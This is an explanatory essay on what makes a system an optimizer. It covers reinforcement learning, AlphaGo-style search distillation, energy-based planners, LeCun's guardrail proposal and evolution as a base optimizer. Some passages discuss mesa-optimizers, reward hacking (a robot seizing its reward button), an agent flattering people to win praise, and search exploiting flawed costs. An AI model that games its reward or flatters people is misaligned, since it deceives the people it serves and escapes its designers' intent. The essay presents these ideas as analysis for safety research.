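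In Flint's terms, a system is retargetable if a tiny change can give it a new target while leaving it equally robust. This captures part of what people want from an explicit objective. Changing a few memory cells can redirect the robot, while no tiny change will make the ball roll to a different place. But the multiplication by 0.5 is also easy to redirect, by changing one number. Something in a retargetable system fixes its target, but the system may not use it to compare options.

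### How many options make a search?

A classifier with 1,000 labels scores each label, and the program returns the one with the highest score. If comparing 1,000 options by score counts as search, then every ordinary classifier is an optimizer, which Hubinger and colleagues clearly didn't intend. One could reply that the scores are the network's finished answer, not evaluations of what would follow from choosing each label. This reply works reasonably well for classifiers, but less well for a network that estimates the chance of winning after each move and plays the move with the highest estimate, because its scores do evaluate what would follow from each choice.

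The planner qualified by comparing only two routes. Demski's simplest case of selection is even smaller, a filter that accepts some things and rejects others in a single pass, and he notes that it can't optimize very much. It seems better to ask how much of the result comes from the comparison. Suppose a program has stored advice that narrows the 64 routes to two, including the cheapest, and then compares their costs and returns the cheaper one. Getting from 64 routes to one takes 6 bits, of which the stored advice supplies 5 and the search at run time supplies 1. Hubinger and colleagues already measure search in bits, as *s*, in their formula for when training favours it, but their definition of an optimizer gives only a yes or a no.

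Counting options can mislead too. A program could receive the formula (*y* − *x*)² + *cy*² with new numbers each time, set the slope to zero and solve for *y* by algebra. It would find the exact best answer each time without trying any candidates. Read literally, the 2019 definition doesn't count this program as an optimizer, but it does count one that gradually approaches the same answer in ten steps.

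### System boundary, timescale and space

Some of the disagreement in the table disappears when people specify the system boundary, meaning which parts count as "the system". A frozen classifier doesn't minimize its training loss, but the classifier together with its training software does, because that system includes gradient descent. Similarly, the policy network alone fails the causal test, but it would pass if the system included retraining under the new rules. Flint goes further and refuses to pick out one part of a whole as the optimizer. He compares the question about the liver to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting.

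Whether a system counts as an optimizer also depends on the timescale. Yudkowsky's example is the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers optimized it in a single effort before it played, but the machine still had to find good moves in every game. A thermostat keeps a room warm over a day, but over one second it is only a switch in some position. Every machine eventually wears out or loses power, so Flint suggests that a definition could require a system to tend towards its target only up to some stated time.

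The remaining choice is the space that a system searches, such as weights in training or lines of play in a game. Calling a system an optimizer is incomplete without specifying that space. A Go network can be the best of an enormous number of networks that training might have produced and still consider only the move it plays. The space is harder to specify for a controller, since it takes only one path. Whoever scores the missile has to decide which other flights it could have made, and the score depends on that decision, just as adding 64 detours to the map changed the score there.

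## Do model-free and model-based reinforcement learning agents fall on opposite sides?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent on rewards. After the agent acts, it receives a numerical reward, and the training software adjusts it so that actions followed by high rewards become more common. Researchers divide the methods into model-free and model-based, where a model, or world model, is anything that predicts what follows from an action. These labels don't correspond to whether an agent optimizes at run time, because an agent can have a model without comparing possible futures before acting, or compare possible futures without having a model.

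### Stored values, policies and models

Q-learning, the best-known model-free method, keeps an estimate of how well things will go after each action in each situation. After every step, it moves the estimate part of the way towards what has just happened:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward + best stored value in the next situation − old value)

The agent then usually takes the action with the highest stored value, but occasionally tries another to keep learning about it. The values fit in a table when the problem is small, and a neural network computes them when it is large.

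Policy gradient methods adjust a policy directly. If a policy network chooses the direct road with probability 30% and the trip turns out cheaper than usual, the training software changes the weights to raise that probability a little. Neither method predicts where an action leads, but a model-based agent does, using rules that its programmers supplied or that it learned from experience.

The route example from the first section shows the difference. A Q-learning agent has driven from A to C many times. It stores a cost of 7 for the route through B and 9 for the direct road, and it takes the route with the lower stored cost. The price of the road from B to C then rises from 4 to 8, so each trip through B costs 11. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first trip raises the stored cost to 7 + 0.5 × (11 − 7) = 9, which ties with the direct road. If the agent keeps its old route in a tie, the second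 trip raises the stored cost to 10, and the agent takes the direct road on the third trip. The planner switches at once if someone gives it the new price.

The delay gets longer when a task has more steps. An agent that stores a cost for each road, rather than for each whole route, first has to learn at B that the cost of the onward road has risen. The number stored at A starts to change only on the following trip. At the same learning rate, this agent makes four trips through B before it switches. It can take much longer to notice that a cost has fallen. If the cost of the road from B to C drops back to 4, the stored cost stays at 10 until the agent happens to try that route again. Psychologists make a similar distinction between habits and goal-directed action in animals.

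### Is picking the highest stored value a search?

The Q-learning agent compares 9 with 7 when it runs, so it might qualify as an optimizer on a literal reading of the 2019 definition.

The comparison also lets the agent respond when its options change. If a landslide closes the road to B, the agent can rule out that road and take the direct one, whereas the signpost would still point drivers to the closed road. But the scores come from past trips. An engineer could replace the table with a list of the best action in each situation, and the agent would behave identically as long as the options and stored values stayed the same. It seems fair to call this a search one step deep, over scores worked out beforehand in training. The search contributes at most one bit of selection with two roads, and about five with the 30 or so legal moves of a typical chess position.

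### Two questions, four kinds of agent

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, separate decision-time planning, where an agent uses its model to select actions, from background planning, where it uses the model to update its policy. Adding the agents that have no explicit model gives four cells:

| | Acts from a learned policy or stored values | Plans before acting |
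|---|---|---|
| No explicit model | Q-learning; a policy network trained by policy gradient | A model-free network that has learned to plan |
| Explicit model | Dyna, Dreamer | AlphaZero, MuZero |

Dyna is a classic design for background planning. A Dyna agent learns a model from real trips and uses it to simulate more trips between them. After one real trip through B at the new price, its stored cost is 9 and its model records a cost of 8 for the road from B to C. It can simulate a second trip before setting out again, and the usual update raises the stored cost to 10. It therefore switches after one real trip instead of two, although it only looks up two numbers when it chooses a road. Dreamer does this with neural networks, learning a compressed model of its environment and training a policy on sequences simulated in the model. When Dreamer acts, the policy picks the action without comparing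 simulated futures.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, searches ahead before each move. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that AlphaZero needed a perfect simulator of the rules, while its successor MuZero learned its own model and searched with that. MuZero's model predicts only the quantities that the search uses, which are future rewards, how good a position is and which actions look promising. It doesn't predict what the board or screen will look like.

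The remaining cell is possible because "model-free" describes what the designers supplied, and a network may learn more than that. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of TreeQN, a Q-learning agent whose designers built a tree search into the network that computes its values, and suggest that an ordinary Q-learning network with enough capacity could learn a similar algorithm by itself. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, report that a model-free agent for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban learned to plan. A later section discusses their evidence.

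### How a search's choices end up in a network

AlphaGo Zero, the version of AlphaGo that learned only from games against itself, shows how closely the two ways of choosing a move can be connected. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a single network that outputs both move probabilities and an estimate of who will win. Monte Carlo tree search uses that network many times before each move.

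Each round of the search starts at the current position and follows one line of play. At every step, the search adds a bonus to the average evaluation of the positions already reached through each move, and takes the move with the highest total. The bonus is large for moves to which the network assigns a high probability and shrinks as the search visits them more. When the line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search updates the averages for all the moves that led there. In training, the program ran 1,600 rounds per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. It then chose its move according to how often the search had visited each one.

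The visit counts also serve as training data. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, but the search finds a flaw in the first move and divides its visits 10%, 80% and 10%. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to move the network's probabilities for this position towards those proportions. The next search starts from better guesses, so it can explore better lines, and its visit counts become the next set of targets. Gradient descent also trains the network to predict the winner of each game. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, uses the same method.

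Researchers call this distillation. It is the amortized optimization described in the second section, except that the network learns to copy answers from a search that it guides itself. The trained network can predict, without searching, what a search would choose.

### Playing with the search switched off

Silver and colleagues measured how much the search still contributed after 40 days of training. They entered the network by itself in a tournament, where it played the move to which it assigned the highest probability. It reached 3,055 on the Elo scale, a rating system in which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The full program, with five seconds per move, reached 5,185. If the scale holds over a gap that large, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

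Still, the bare network was a strong player. AlphaGo Fan, which used search and beat the European champion in 2015, rated 3,144 in the same tournament. With a single forward pass, the bare network achieved most of the skill that DeepMind's earlier program had got from looking ahead, but adding the search used in its training raised its rating by another 2,130 points.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (first titled "Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search"), tested how well a network could play chess by imitating a search program. They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This gave them about 15 billion training examples. They trained transformers with up to 270 million weights to predict these estimates. To play,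 the program uses the network to evaluate each legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

Against humans in fast games on the website Lichess, the program earned a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Memory can't account for this, since nearly every chess game soon reaches positions that nobody has recorded. Against other programs it did less well, with a rating of 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that humans tend to resign lost positions while bots play on, and that bots punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely. They also ran a tournament among the programs:

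| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest transformer | – | 2299 | – |
| Stockfish 16, the transformer's teacher | – | – | 2711 |

AlphaZero and Leela scored more than 400 points higher with 400 rounds of search than with the better of their two networks alone. The transformer finished about 400 points behind its teacher. Comparisons between rows are less reliable, because the programs differ in their training and in the game history they receive as input.

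"Without search" also needs some qualification. A value network only scores positions, so a program that plays by one has to work out the position after each legal move and compare the scores, which is a search one move deep. The transformer program also compares moves, but its network takes the move as part of its input, so the program doesn't compute the next position. In overwhelmingly won positions, many moves had a predicted winning chance of almost 100%. The network could recognize that the position was winning but had no plan to carry from one move to the next, and the program sometimes never finished the game. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them scored above 99%.

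Later work has narrowed the gap without closing it. *Stop Regressing* (2024) changed how the training software scores the network's errors, and the same kind of transformer matched AlphaZero with search on chess puzzles, though puzzles are a narrower test than whole games. According to Ruoss and colleagues, the Leela developers' transformers beat the 2024 networks at similar size with less computation. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes one of these transformers as playing at grandmaster level from its policy network alone, with one forward pass per move. The paper's own match is weak evidence for that description, since the network's 5–0 win was against a human rated a little over 2100, well below a grandmaster.

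Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, returned to search. They trained a transformer to predict the value of moves, keep track of the board, and name the engine's preferred move, which removed the need for outside help in won positions. They then added a tree search, which made the program substantially stronger. It reached grandmaster level while considering between 100 and 1,000 moves per decision, compared with AlphaZero's roughly 10,000 simulations.

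### What planning contributes in MuZero

Board games may exaggerate how much an agent gains by searching when it acts. Hamrick and colleagues tested versions of MuZero on eight tasks: three computer games, the puzzle Sokoban, Go on a small board and three simulated bodies to control. They switched its search on or off separately for producing training targets, choosing actions during training and choosing actions in the final test. They scored each version on a scale from 0%, for an untrained agent, to 100%, for full MuZero.

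A version that looked only one step ahead to produce its targets, and acted from its policy, had a median score of 46.7%. Using full search only to produce the targets raised this to 68.5%, and using it only to choose actions during training raised it to 66.7%. Using it for both raised the score to 90.3%, although the agent did not search during the test. Searching during the test as well added the last ten points or so. Only Go and Acrobot, in which the agent has to swing a two-jointed arm upright, benefited strongly from search during the test.

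Most of MuZero's advantage on these tasks came from using search during training, and much of the planning needed for that was shallow. Even in Go and Sokoban, agents trained with a search two steps deep did reasonably well. This supports treating the two axes separately, since an agent can owe much of its skill to planning during training and still do no planning when it acts. The result may not hold under changed conditions, because the main comparison tested agents on the tasks they had trained on, where stored answers should do best.

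Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on a small Pac-Man-like game and moved them to unfamiliar mazes, where search helped less than one might expect. Planning with the learned model helped very slightly, then hurt as errors built up over longer imagined sequences. Giving the search a perfect simulator helped more, but the agents still scored far below what they would have achieved by training on the new mazes. The planner in the route example adapts at once because it only needs to know three road costs. MuZero's search also relies on learned estimates of how good each position is, which may be wrong in a maze it has never seen.

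In another test, the researchers replaced MuZero's selective search with one that tried every action in turn. Performance collapsed, even with the perfect simulator, apparently because the learned values were unreliable for actions that the policy would rarely choose. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found a similar weakness in the learned model, which became less accurate for behavior that differed from its training data. The policy steers the search toward behavior closer to that data, where the predictions are better. MuZero does search, but the results depend heavily on the policy and values it has already learned.

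### Is reward what a trained agent optimizes?

Textbooks often say that a reinforcement learning agent learns to maximize reward. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner disputed the usual reading of this claim for model-free policy gradient methods. In these methods, reward changes the weights so that the computations that led to a rewarded action become more likely to run again in similar situations, but those computations need not be about reward.

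Turner imagines a robot that learns to put rubbish in a bin from rewards that a person delivers by pressing a button. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the rubbish going in the bin, such as recognizing litter and reaching for it. Turner argues that even if the robot later works out what the button does, it has no particular reason to seize the button, because its training strengthened decisions about rubbish. If pressing the button would retrain the robot to press the button instead, less rubbish would end up in the bin, which gives the robot a reason not to press it.

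Turner uses "reward optimizer" to mean an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. An agent could fit that description with no search and no internal representation of reward, because the description concerns which outcomes the agent favours, while the 2019 definition concerns how the agent arrives at its choices. The two works agree that the training objective doesn't automatically become the agent's own, and one of the 2019 paper's co-authors replied that the paper already contained Turner's basic point.

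Other readers thought Turner had ruled out too much. One objection is that a capable agent that understands its situation would score at least as well by doing whatever leads to reward as by doing the task, and better when the two differ, for instance if the person sometimes presses the button by mistake. Over a long training run, gradient descent should then favour the agent that pursues reward. This depends on whether the agent meets enough of those cases in training, and Turner thinks an agent already set on the task might avoid them. In 2025 he moved some way towards his critics. Language models are trained on text about rewards before their reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning may strengthen thoughts about reward that are already there. He still predicted that ordinary training wouldn't by itself turn a model into a reward optimizer.

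*When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online discussion of the essay, raises a different objection using a machine with two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right gives nothing. A simple network with no input learns to choose left, and if the levers are swapped after training stops, it keeps choosing left forever. A second network has a memory, sees its past rewards, and is trained while the levers are repeatedly swapped. With its weights then frozen, it responds to another swap by choosing the wrong lever perhaps five times before switching. The discussion concludes that a model-free training method has produced a model-based agent that optimizes reward.

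The example shows that a policy gradient method can produce an agent that responds to reward at run time, provided the agent can see its rewards. It is weaker evidence of optimization in the 2019 sense. According to the same reply, a one-line rule that switches levers when recent rewards are too low could replace the network and use a tiny fraction of the computation, much as a price threshold could replace the route planner.

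Turner's argument was never meant to cover every kind of agent, and he suggested that the key factor might be how much of an agent's computation is search at run time. Another reply treats AlphaGo as a clear case of a program that optimizes for reward, because it searches for moves that lead to a win. This is nearly right, but the search can depend on a prediction of the reward. The original AlphaGo estimated its chances partly by playing simulated games to the end. AlphaGo Zero dropped that step, so unless a line of play reaches the end of the game, its search relies on the network's estimate of who will win. Where that estimate is wrong, the search can steer the game towards a losing position that the network scores as a win.

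## How do systems designed to optimize at inference work?

AlphaGo Zero can search because Go has a limited list of legal moves. A robot arm has no such list, since it can move by any amount in any direction, and neither does a program that restores blurred photographs. Designers can still make these systems optimize at run time by training a network to score possible answers and then having the program search for one with a good score.

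### Searching over answers with the weights fixed

An energy function E(*x*, *y*) takes an input *x* and a candidate answer *y* and returns a single number, called the energy, which is low when the answer fits the input. At run time, the program holds *x* and the weights fixed and looks for the *y* with the lowest energy.

Suppose the energy is (*y*² − *x*)², a formula that stands in for the trained network that would compute the energy in a real system. For *x* = 4, the energy is 0 at two answers, 2 and −2. The slope with respect to *y* is 4*y*(*y*² − 4). At *y* = 1 the slope is −12, so a step size of 0.05 moves *y* to 1.6. The next steps take it to 2.06, then 1.96, and towards 2, overshooting by less each time. From *y* = −1, the same procedure goes to −1.6, −2.06, −1.96 and towards −2.

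An engineer could instead train a one-shot model by squared error on examples in which the answer to 4 is 2 half the time and −2 the other half. Given 4, this model returns 0, the average of the two answers, which is the failure that Amos described. The energy at 0 is 16, so checking the energy would have revealed the mistake.

A badly chosen search can fail even when the energy function is perfect. The slope is zero at *y* = 0, so a search that starts there never moves. For *x* = 9, the step size that worked before moves *y* from 1 to 2.6, then 3.76, then −0.13, and *y* never settles on 3.

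*A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006) describes the general method, in which inference minimizes an energy and learning minimizes a loss. The loss is low when the energy function gives the right answer a lower energy than any wrong one. Training therefore lowers the energy of the right answer and raises the energies of wrong ones, particularly the wrong answer that currently has the lowest energy.

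A program can compute the energy of every possible answer if there are only a few, and it can search with gradient steps if the answers vary continuously and the energy is smooth. In practice the search is often approximate and may miss the answer with the lowest energy. Energies have arbitrary units, so two separately trained energy functions can't simply be added.

The energy-based framework is so broad that a model can be written in terms of energy without doing much optimizing at run time. LeCun and colleagues' opening example assigns a picture to one of six categories by computing six energies and picking the lowest, which an ordinary classifier could do.

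### Building the planner into the network

Some researchers put the search inside the network so that gradient descent could train it to search well. *TreeQN and ATreeC* (2017) introduced TreeQN, a Q-learning agent with a built-in tree search, and ATreeC, which builds the tree into its policy instead. Both agents choose from a short list of actions, and the tree consists of the network's predictions, in its internal representation, of where those actions would lead. On a box-pushing task and a set of Atari games, the agents outperformed counterparts without the tree. The researchers left for later work the problems of training deeper trees efficiently, getting the tree to contain plans that a person could interpret, and adding a smart way to explore.

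*Universal Planning Networks* (2018) describes a planner for continuous actions. It starts with a random sequence of actions, with values between −1 and 1. A learned model predicts where the sequence would lead, and the planner measures the distance between that prediction and an image of the goal, using the network's internal representation of each. It adjusts the actions by gradient descent to reduce this distance, then repeats the process.

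One optimization is nested inside another. At run time, the planner adjusts the actions while the weights stay fixed. During training, the software adjusts the weights so that this planning works better. It can do so because the planning steps form one long calculation, and the software can compute gradients through all of it.

### LeCun's reactive and planning modes

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed a complete agent built around planning of this kind. It is a position paper and reports no experiments. The agent has two ways of acting:

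- In **Mode-1**, a policy network turns the agent's estimate of its situation directly into an action, without using the world model or the cost.
- In **Mode-2**, the agent proposes a sequence of actions, and its world model predicts the states that would follow. A cost module gives each predicted state an energy and adds them up. The agent then changes the actions to lower the total, and repeats this until it has a low-cost sequence.

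In Mode-2, the agent carries out only the first action or first few, looks at the result, and plans again. Control engineers have done this since the 1950s and call it model-predictive control. LeCun notes that in his version the agent learns the world model and at least part of the cost function. He doesn't fix the number of steps or the search method. Gradient descent suits smooth costs, and tree search may suit a small set of actions better. In slides for a talk, LeCun (2023) called such systems "objective-driven AI".

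### Energy-based prediction of text

*Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to predicting text, video and images. An ordinary language model computes the probabilities of the next token (a word or piece of a word) in one forward pass. An Energy-Based Transformer starts with random probabilities, computes an energy that measures how badly they fit the text so far, and changes them by gradient descent to lower that energy. Training usually ran two or three of these steps, compared the result with the actual next token, and adjusted the weights so that the descent would end closer to it. Training with more steps was unstable.

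At run time, the model can take extra steps, or start from several random points and keep the result with the lowest energy. Gladstone and colleagues measured the effect using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. On four datasets unlike the training data, extra computation improved perplexity by up to 29%. An ordinary transformer did not improve, because repeating a forward pass gives the same output.

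The ordinary transformer had no chance to improve in this comparison, because Gladstone and colleagues found that models this small, with about 6 million weights outside their vocabulary tables, did not benefit from writing out intermediate reasoning, the usual way to give such models extra computation. The results on other datasets are more informative. The energy-based model had a slightly worse perplexity than the ordinary one on its training data source (33.4 against 31.4) but did better on three of the four other datasets, including school mathematics problems (43.3 against 49.6). The largest models they trained had about 800 million weights, so it is unknown whether the advantage survives at the size of commercial models. The energy-based model also needs more computation for each prediction because it has to compute slopes.

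The method did badly when many answers were right. For captions like "giraffe with a long neck", which hundreds of photographs might fit, the models often produced blurred images. Gladstone and colleagues think that training shaped the energy into a single valley around each example, and that neighbouring valleys merged into one centred on their average. In the toy problem, the search avoided the average because the energy had separate valleys at 2 and −2. If the learned energy is lowest at the average, more searching only brings the output closer to the average.

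### Planning a robot's movements

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes V-JEPA 2-AC, a robot-arm planner tested on physical robots. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, LeCun's name for a model that predicts a compressed internal description of what will happen instead of every pixel. The V-JEPA 2 team first trained a network on internet video, then froze it and used under 62 hours of robot recordings to train a predictor of how a given movement changes the description.

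A person gives the robot a task by supplying a picture of the goal. The energy is the distance between the predicted description after a movement and the description of the goal picture. Each movement consists of seven numbers, three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it opens.

The planner minimizes this energy with the cross-entropy method, which needs no gradients. It samples random movements from a Gaussian, scores them, and fits a new Gaussian to the best ones. In the reported timing test, it drew 800 samples in each of 10 rounds, or about 8,000 movements for each action, and returned the mean of the final Gaussian. It planned only one movement ahead. The robot then moved, took a new picture and planned again.

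The method relies on a well-shaped energy. If the best samples in the toy problem were split evenly between 2 and −2, their average would be near 0, the same bad answer the one-shot model gave. The V-JEPA 2 paper plots the energy for one reaching task, and the surface is fairly smooth with a single dip. The correct movement was 0.1 units in one direction, but the energy was lowest at about 0.05. The arm could still reach the goal because it planned again after each movement, and in three reaching tests it got within 4 cm.

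The team compared the planner with Octo, a policy network that learned to imitate recorded robot movements. They tested both in two laboratories that did not appear in the training recordings, with ten trials per task in each.

| Task | Octo, no planning | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grip a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grip a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
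| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and put it down elsewhere | 10% | 65% |

Twenty trials per task leave a wide margin of error, but the gap on most tasks is too large to be luck. The two systems also differ in their training, so the planning may not explain the whole gap. The team had to try several camera positions before finding one that worked well.

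They also ran the same search with Cosmos, a model that predicts video instead of compressed descriptions. Cosmos took 4 minutes per action with 80 samples per round, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds with 800. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review of world models, describes this as a 15-fold speed advantage, but the advantage per movement scored is about 150-fold. Cosmos never completed a pick-and-place task, though both models succeeded at gripping the box 20% of the time.

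For pick-and-place tasks, a person had to supply two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. A planner that looks one movement ahead can't find these stages when the first one doesn't bring the scene closer to the final picture. Looking further ahead is difficult because prediction errors build up and the number of possible sequences of movements grows exponentially.

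Later work has mostly kept this kind of search and tried to improve the model or the energy. *VJEPA* (2026), which is separate from V-JEPA and whose V stands for "variational", describes an approach in which training shapes the internal descriptions so that the distance between two states reflects how hard it is to get from one to the other. This helps when the way to a goal starts with a move away from it, as when a robot has to go around a wall. *RoboJEPA* (2026) keeps V-JEPA's video network frozen and trains the movement predictor at a larger scale. According to the paper, the cross-entropy method and a similar sampling method are still the main methods used when there are many action numbers to search over. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) instead tries to learn a set of actions that suits the planner.

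### Are such systems easier to control?

LeCun argues that giving an agent an objective is simpler than programming its behaviour, because the engineer doesn't have to foresee every situation. He also considers it more robust, because the agent can find a new way to satisfy its objective when conditions change. The route planner has this advantage over the signpost. V-JEPA 2-AC has it too, since a person can give the robot a different task by supplying a different picture, without retraining the model.

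LeCun proposes keeping such an agent safe by permanently fixing part of its cost. This part, the intrinsic cost, could assign high energy to extreme heat, wielding dangerous tools or human pain. He writes that it must be closed to learning and outside modification, to prevent "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". Engineers often call such a fixed cost a guardrail. Another part of the cost, the critic, is trainable and predicts future intrinsic costs.

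A planner's behaviour can change even when a term in its objective is fixed. In the route example, the road through B has a cost of 7 and the direct road has a cost of 9. Suppose the road through B passes a school, and an engineer adds a permanent penalty of 3 for passing it. The total rises to 10, so the planner takes the direct road. But in LeCun's design, another module multiplies each cost term by a weight that depends on the task. If it sets the penalty's weight to 0.5, the total is 8.5 and the planner sends drivers past the school. The engineer could instead forbid routes past the school, but this works only if the planner knows where the school is. Similarly, LeCun's intrinsic cost scores states that a learned perception module estimates or a learned world model predicts, so an agent that fails to predict someone's pain assigns no cost to it.

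Search can make such errors worse because it can select answers with mistakenly low energy. Suppose a network learns the energy (*y*² − 4)² accurately from training examples that all lie between −3 and 3, but mistakenly gives *y* = 7 an energy of −1 instead of 2,025. Gradient steps from 1 still end near 2, a correct answer. A program that tries every whole number from −10 to 10 returns 7, so the more thorough search gives a far worse answer.

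Gladstone and colleagues saw signs of this in their text models. Early in training, keeping the best of 10 predictions was sometimes worse than keeping the best of 2, probably because a larger sample was more likely to include a bad prediction with a low energy. The problem shrank as the models trained on more text, which suggests that better energy functions can withstand more search. But this test used the same kind of text as training, and errors are more likely on unfamiliar inputs. To avoid such inputs, the V-JEPA 2 team limited each movement to about 13 cm, because larger ones were rare in the training recordings. Hamrick and colleagues' finding that MuZero's performance collapsed when its search tried every action also suggests that unfamiliar inputs can cause problems for search.

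The objective may also leave something out. LeCun's list of possible drives for a robot includes finding human praise rewarding. An agent that searched well for praise could get it by flattery, and a flawless world model would only make it better at flattering. LeCun's comparison with programmed behaviour still seems right, since an engineer who writes rules can leave things out too. But a planner can respond to a gap in its objective with actions that no engineer considered.

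### Where the category blurs

In the toy problem, one gradient step with a step size of 0.05 replaces *y* with

*y* × (1 + 0.2*x* − 0.2*y*²)

An engineer can write three such steps as three layers of a network, which researchers call unrolling. Given *x* = 4 and a starting value of 1, the layers produce 1.6, 2.06 and 1.96. The computation is the same as before, but the program has no loop and never calculates an energy. Unlike the steps in the earlier quadratic problem, these don't reduce to a single multiplication, so the network needs its separate layers.

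Training can then take the layers further from the original search. *Unsupervised Visuomotor Control through Distributional Planning Networks* (2019) extends Universal Planning Networks with a fixed number of gradient steps, each with its own learned step size. If training could change every number in every layer separately, the layers might no longer descend any energy function. Someone with the energy function can run a fourth step or check the answer's score, which three separately trained layers don't allow.

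Diffusion models, which generate many of today's AI images, are another borderline case. They start from random noise and remove a little of it at each of many steps. Gladstone and colleagues explain that such a model can be seen as predicting the slope of an energy function without computing the energy itself. The model can move towards better images but, in practice, needs a separate network to judge which of two finished images is better. It also follows a fixed schedule and typically gains little from more steps than it had in training. Read literally, the 2019 definition excludes diffusion models because they don't explicitly represent an objective, but includes energy-based models that take much the same steps.

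A system can also use planning to train a policy. LeCun suggests running Mode-2 to find good actions and then training the Mode-1 policy to produce them directly, as AlphaGo Zero's network learns from its search. The agent can then use the policy alone or as the starting point for a shorter search. The V-JEPA 2 paper suggests a similar approach to reduce the model's planning time of 16 seconds per action.

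## What does evolution show, having produced both reflexes and planning?

LeCun's proposed agent has a fast policy and a planner because its engineers would build in both. Many animals also react instantly in some situations and think ahead in others, though no one designed them to. Natural selection keeps the variants that leave more descendants, so living things are optimized systems, and some of them also search among options when they act. Before anyone looked for planning inside trained networks, evolution had already shown that an optimization process that does no planning can produce creatures that plan.

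### Plants, people and contraceptives

Hubinger and colleagues use evolution to introduce the terms "base optimizer" and "mesa-optimizer". Roughly, natural selection selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, the number of copies of its genes that an organism passes on, through its own offspring or by helping relatives. Most organisms, such as plants, aren't trying to achieve anything and only carry out responses that selection has already fixed. Human brains also run goal-directed optimization, so people can do things with no precedent in their evolutionary history, such as building computers. Evolution is therefore the base optimizer, and the brain is a mesa-optimizer.

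Human objectives also differ from evolution's. Few people care how common their gene variants are in the population, and someone who decides not to have children may achieve their own goals while doing badly by evolution's measure. Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022) gives a plausible account of how this difference arose. Simple animals inherit rules like "mate with anything that has a red dot on its back", which would lead an insect to try to mate with a Japanese flag. More complicated animals inherit drives such as hunger and work out for themselves how to satisfy them, for example by opening a fridge. Before contraceptives, a sex drive led to children reliably enough that selection had little to correct. Selection also could not easily have given animals the goal of spreading their genes, since the reptiles and early apes it acted on had no concept of a gene.

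*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay about slow outer optimizers that train fast inner ones, notes that evolution plays no role at "runtime". It quotes the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who called organisms "adaptation-executers" rather than fitness-maximizers because selection can't adjust an individual's behaviour in a particular situation. Similarly, the training loss can't adjust a frozen network's behaviour. An adaptation-executer can still search, because a brain that compares plans is itself an adaptation, and a person who uses it is executing that adaptation.

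### Dennett's ladder

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett sorted creatures by how they find good behaviour. A Darwinian creature has a fixed design, and if the design is bad, the creature dies. A Skinnerian creature, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, tries different responses and repeats those that bring rewards. A Popperian creature tests its options in an inner model of the world and discards the bad ones before acting. It is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that this lets our hypotheses die in our place. Dennett added a fourth kind, Gregorian creatures, which get tools for thinking, such as words, from their culture.

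Trial and error happens across generations for Darwinian creatures, in the animal's own behaviour for Skinnerian creatures, and inside the head for Popperian creatures. A Skinnerian creature resembles the Q-learning agent that had to drive the expensive road before it changed its route, and a Popperian creature resembles the route planner. Only the Popperian creature clearly meets the 2019 definition of an optimizer when it acts.

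The ladder describes what a creature can do but not how it produced a particular action. A person who can plan a dinner still pulls a hand off a hot stove by reflex. To tell which process is at work, an observer has to find a situation where reflex and planning would produce different behavior, and this has proved hard even with a wasp.

### The wasp at its burrow

After paralysing a cricket, a female digger wasp leaves it at the entrance to her burrow, goes inside briefly, then comes out and drags it in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in again. In the version that cognitive scientists know, she repeats this forever. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such mindless routine, after the wasp's genus, *Sphex*. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the story repeatedly over 30 years.

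In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the anecdote about the Sphex wasp to the French naturalist Henri Fabre and found that the results had been mixed from the start.

| Observer | Wasps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | Several colonies of one *Sphex* species | One wasp repeated the visit 40 times, but in another colony wasps took the cricket straight in after a few tries |
| George and Elizabeth Peckham, around 1900 | One American *Sphex* on several days | Took the prey straight in after four to seven repeats |
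| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 repeats, then straight in |
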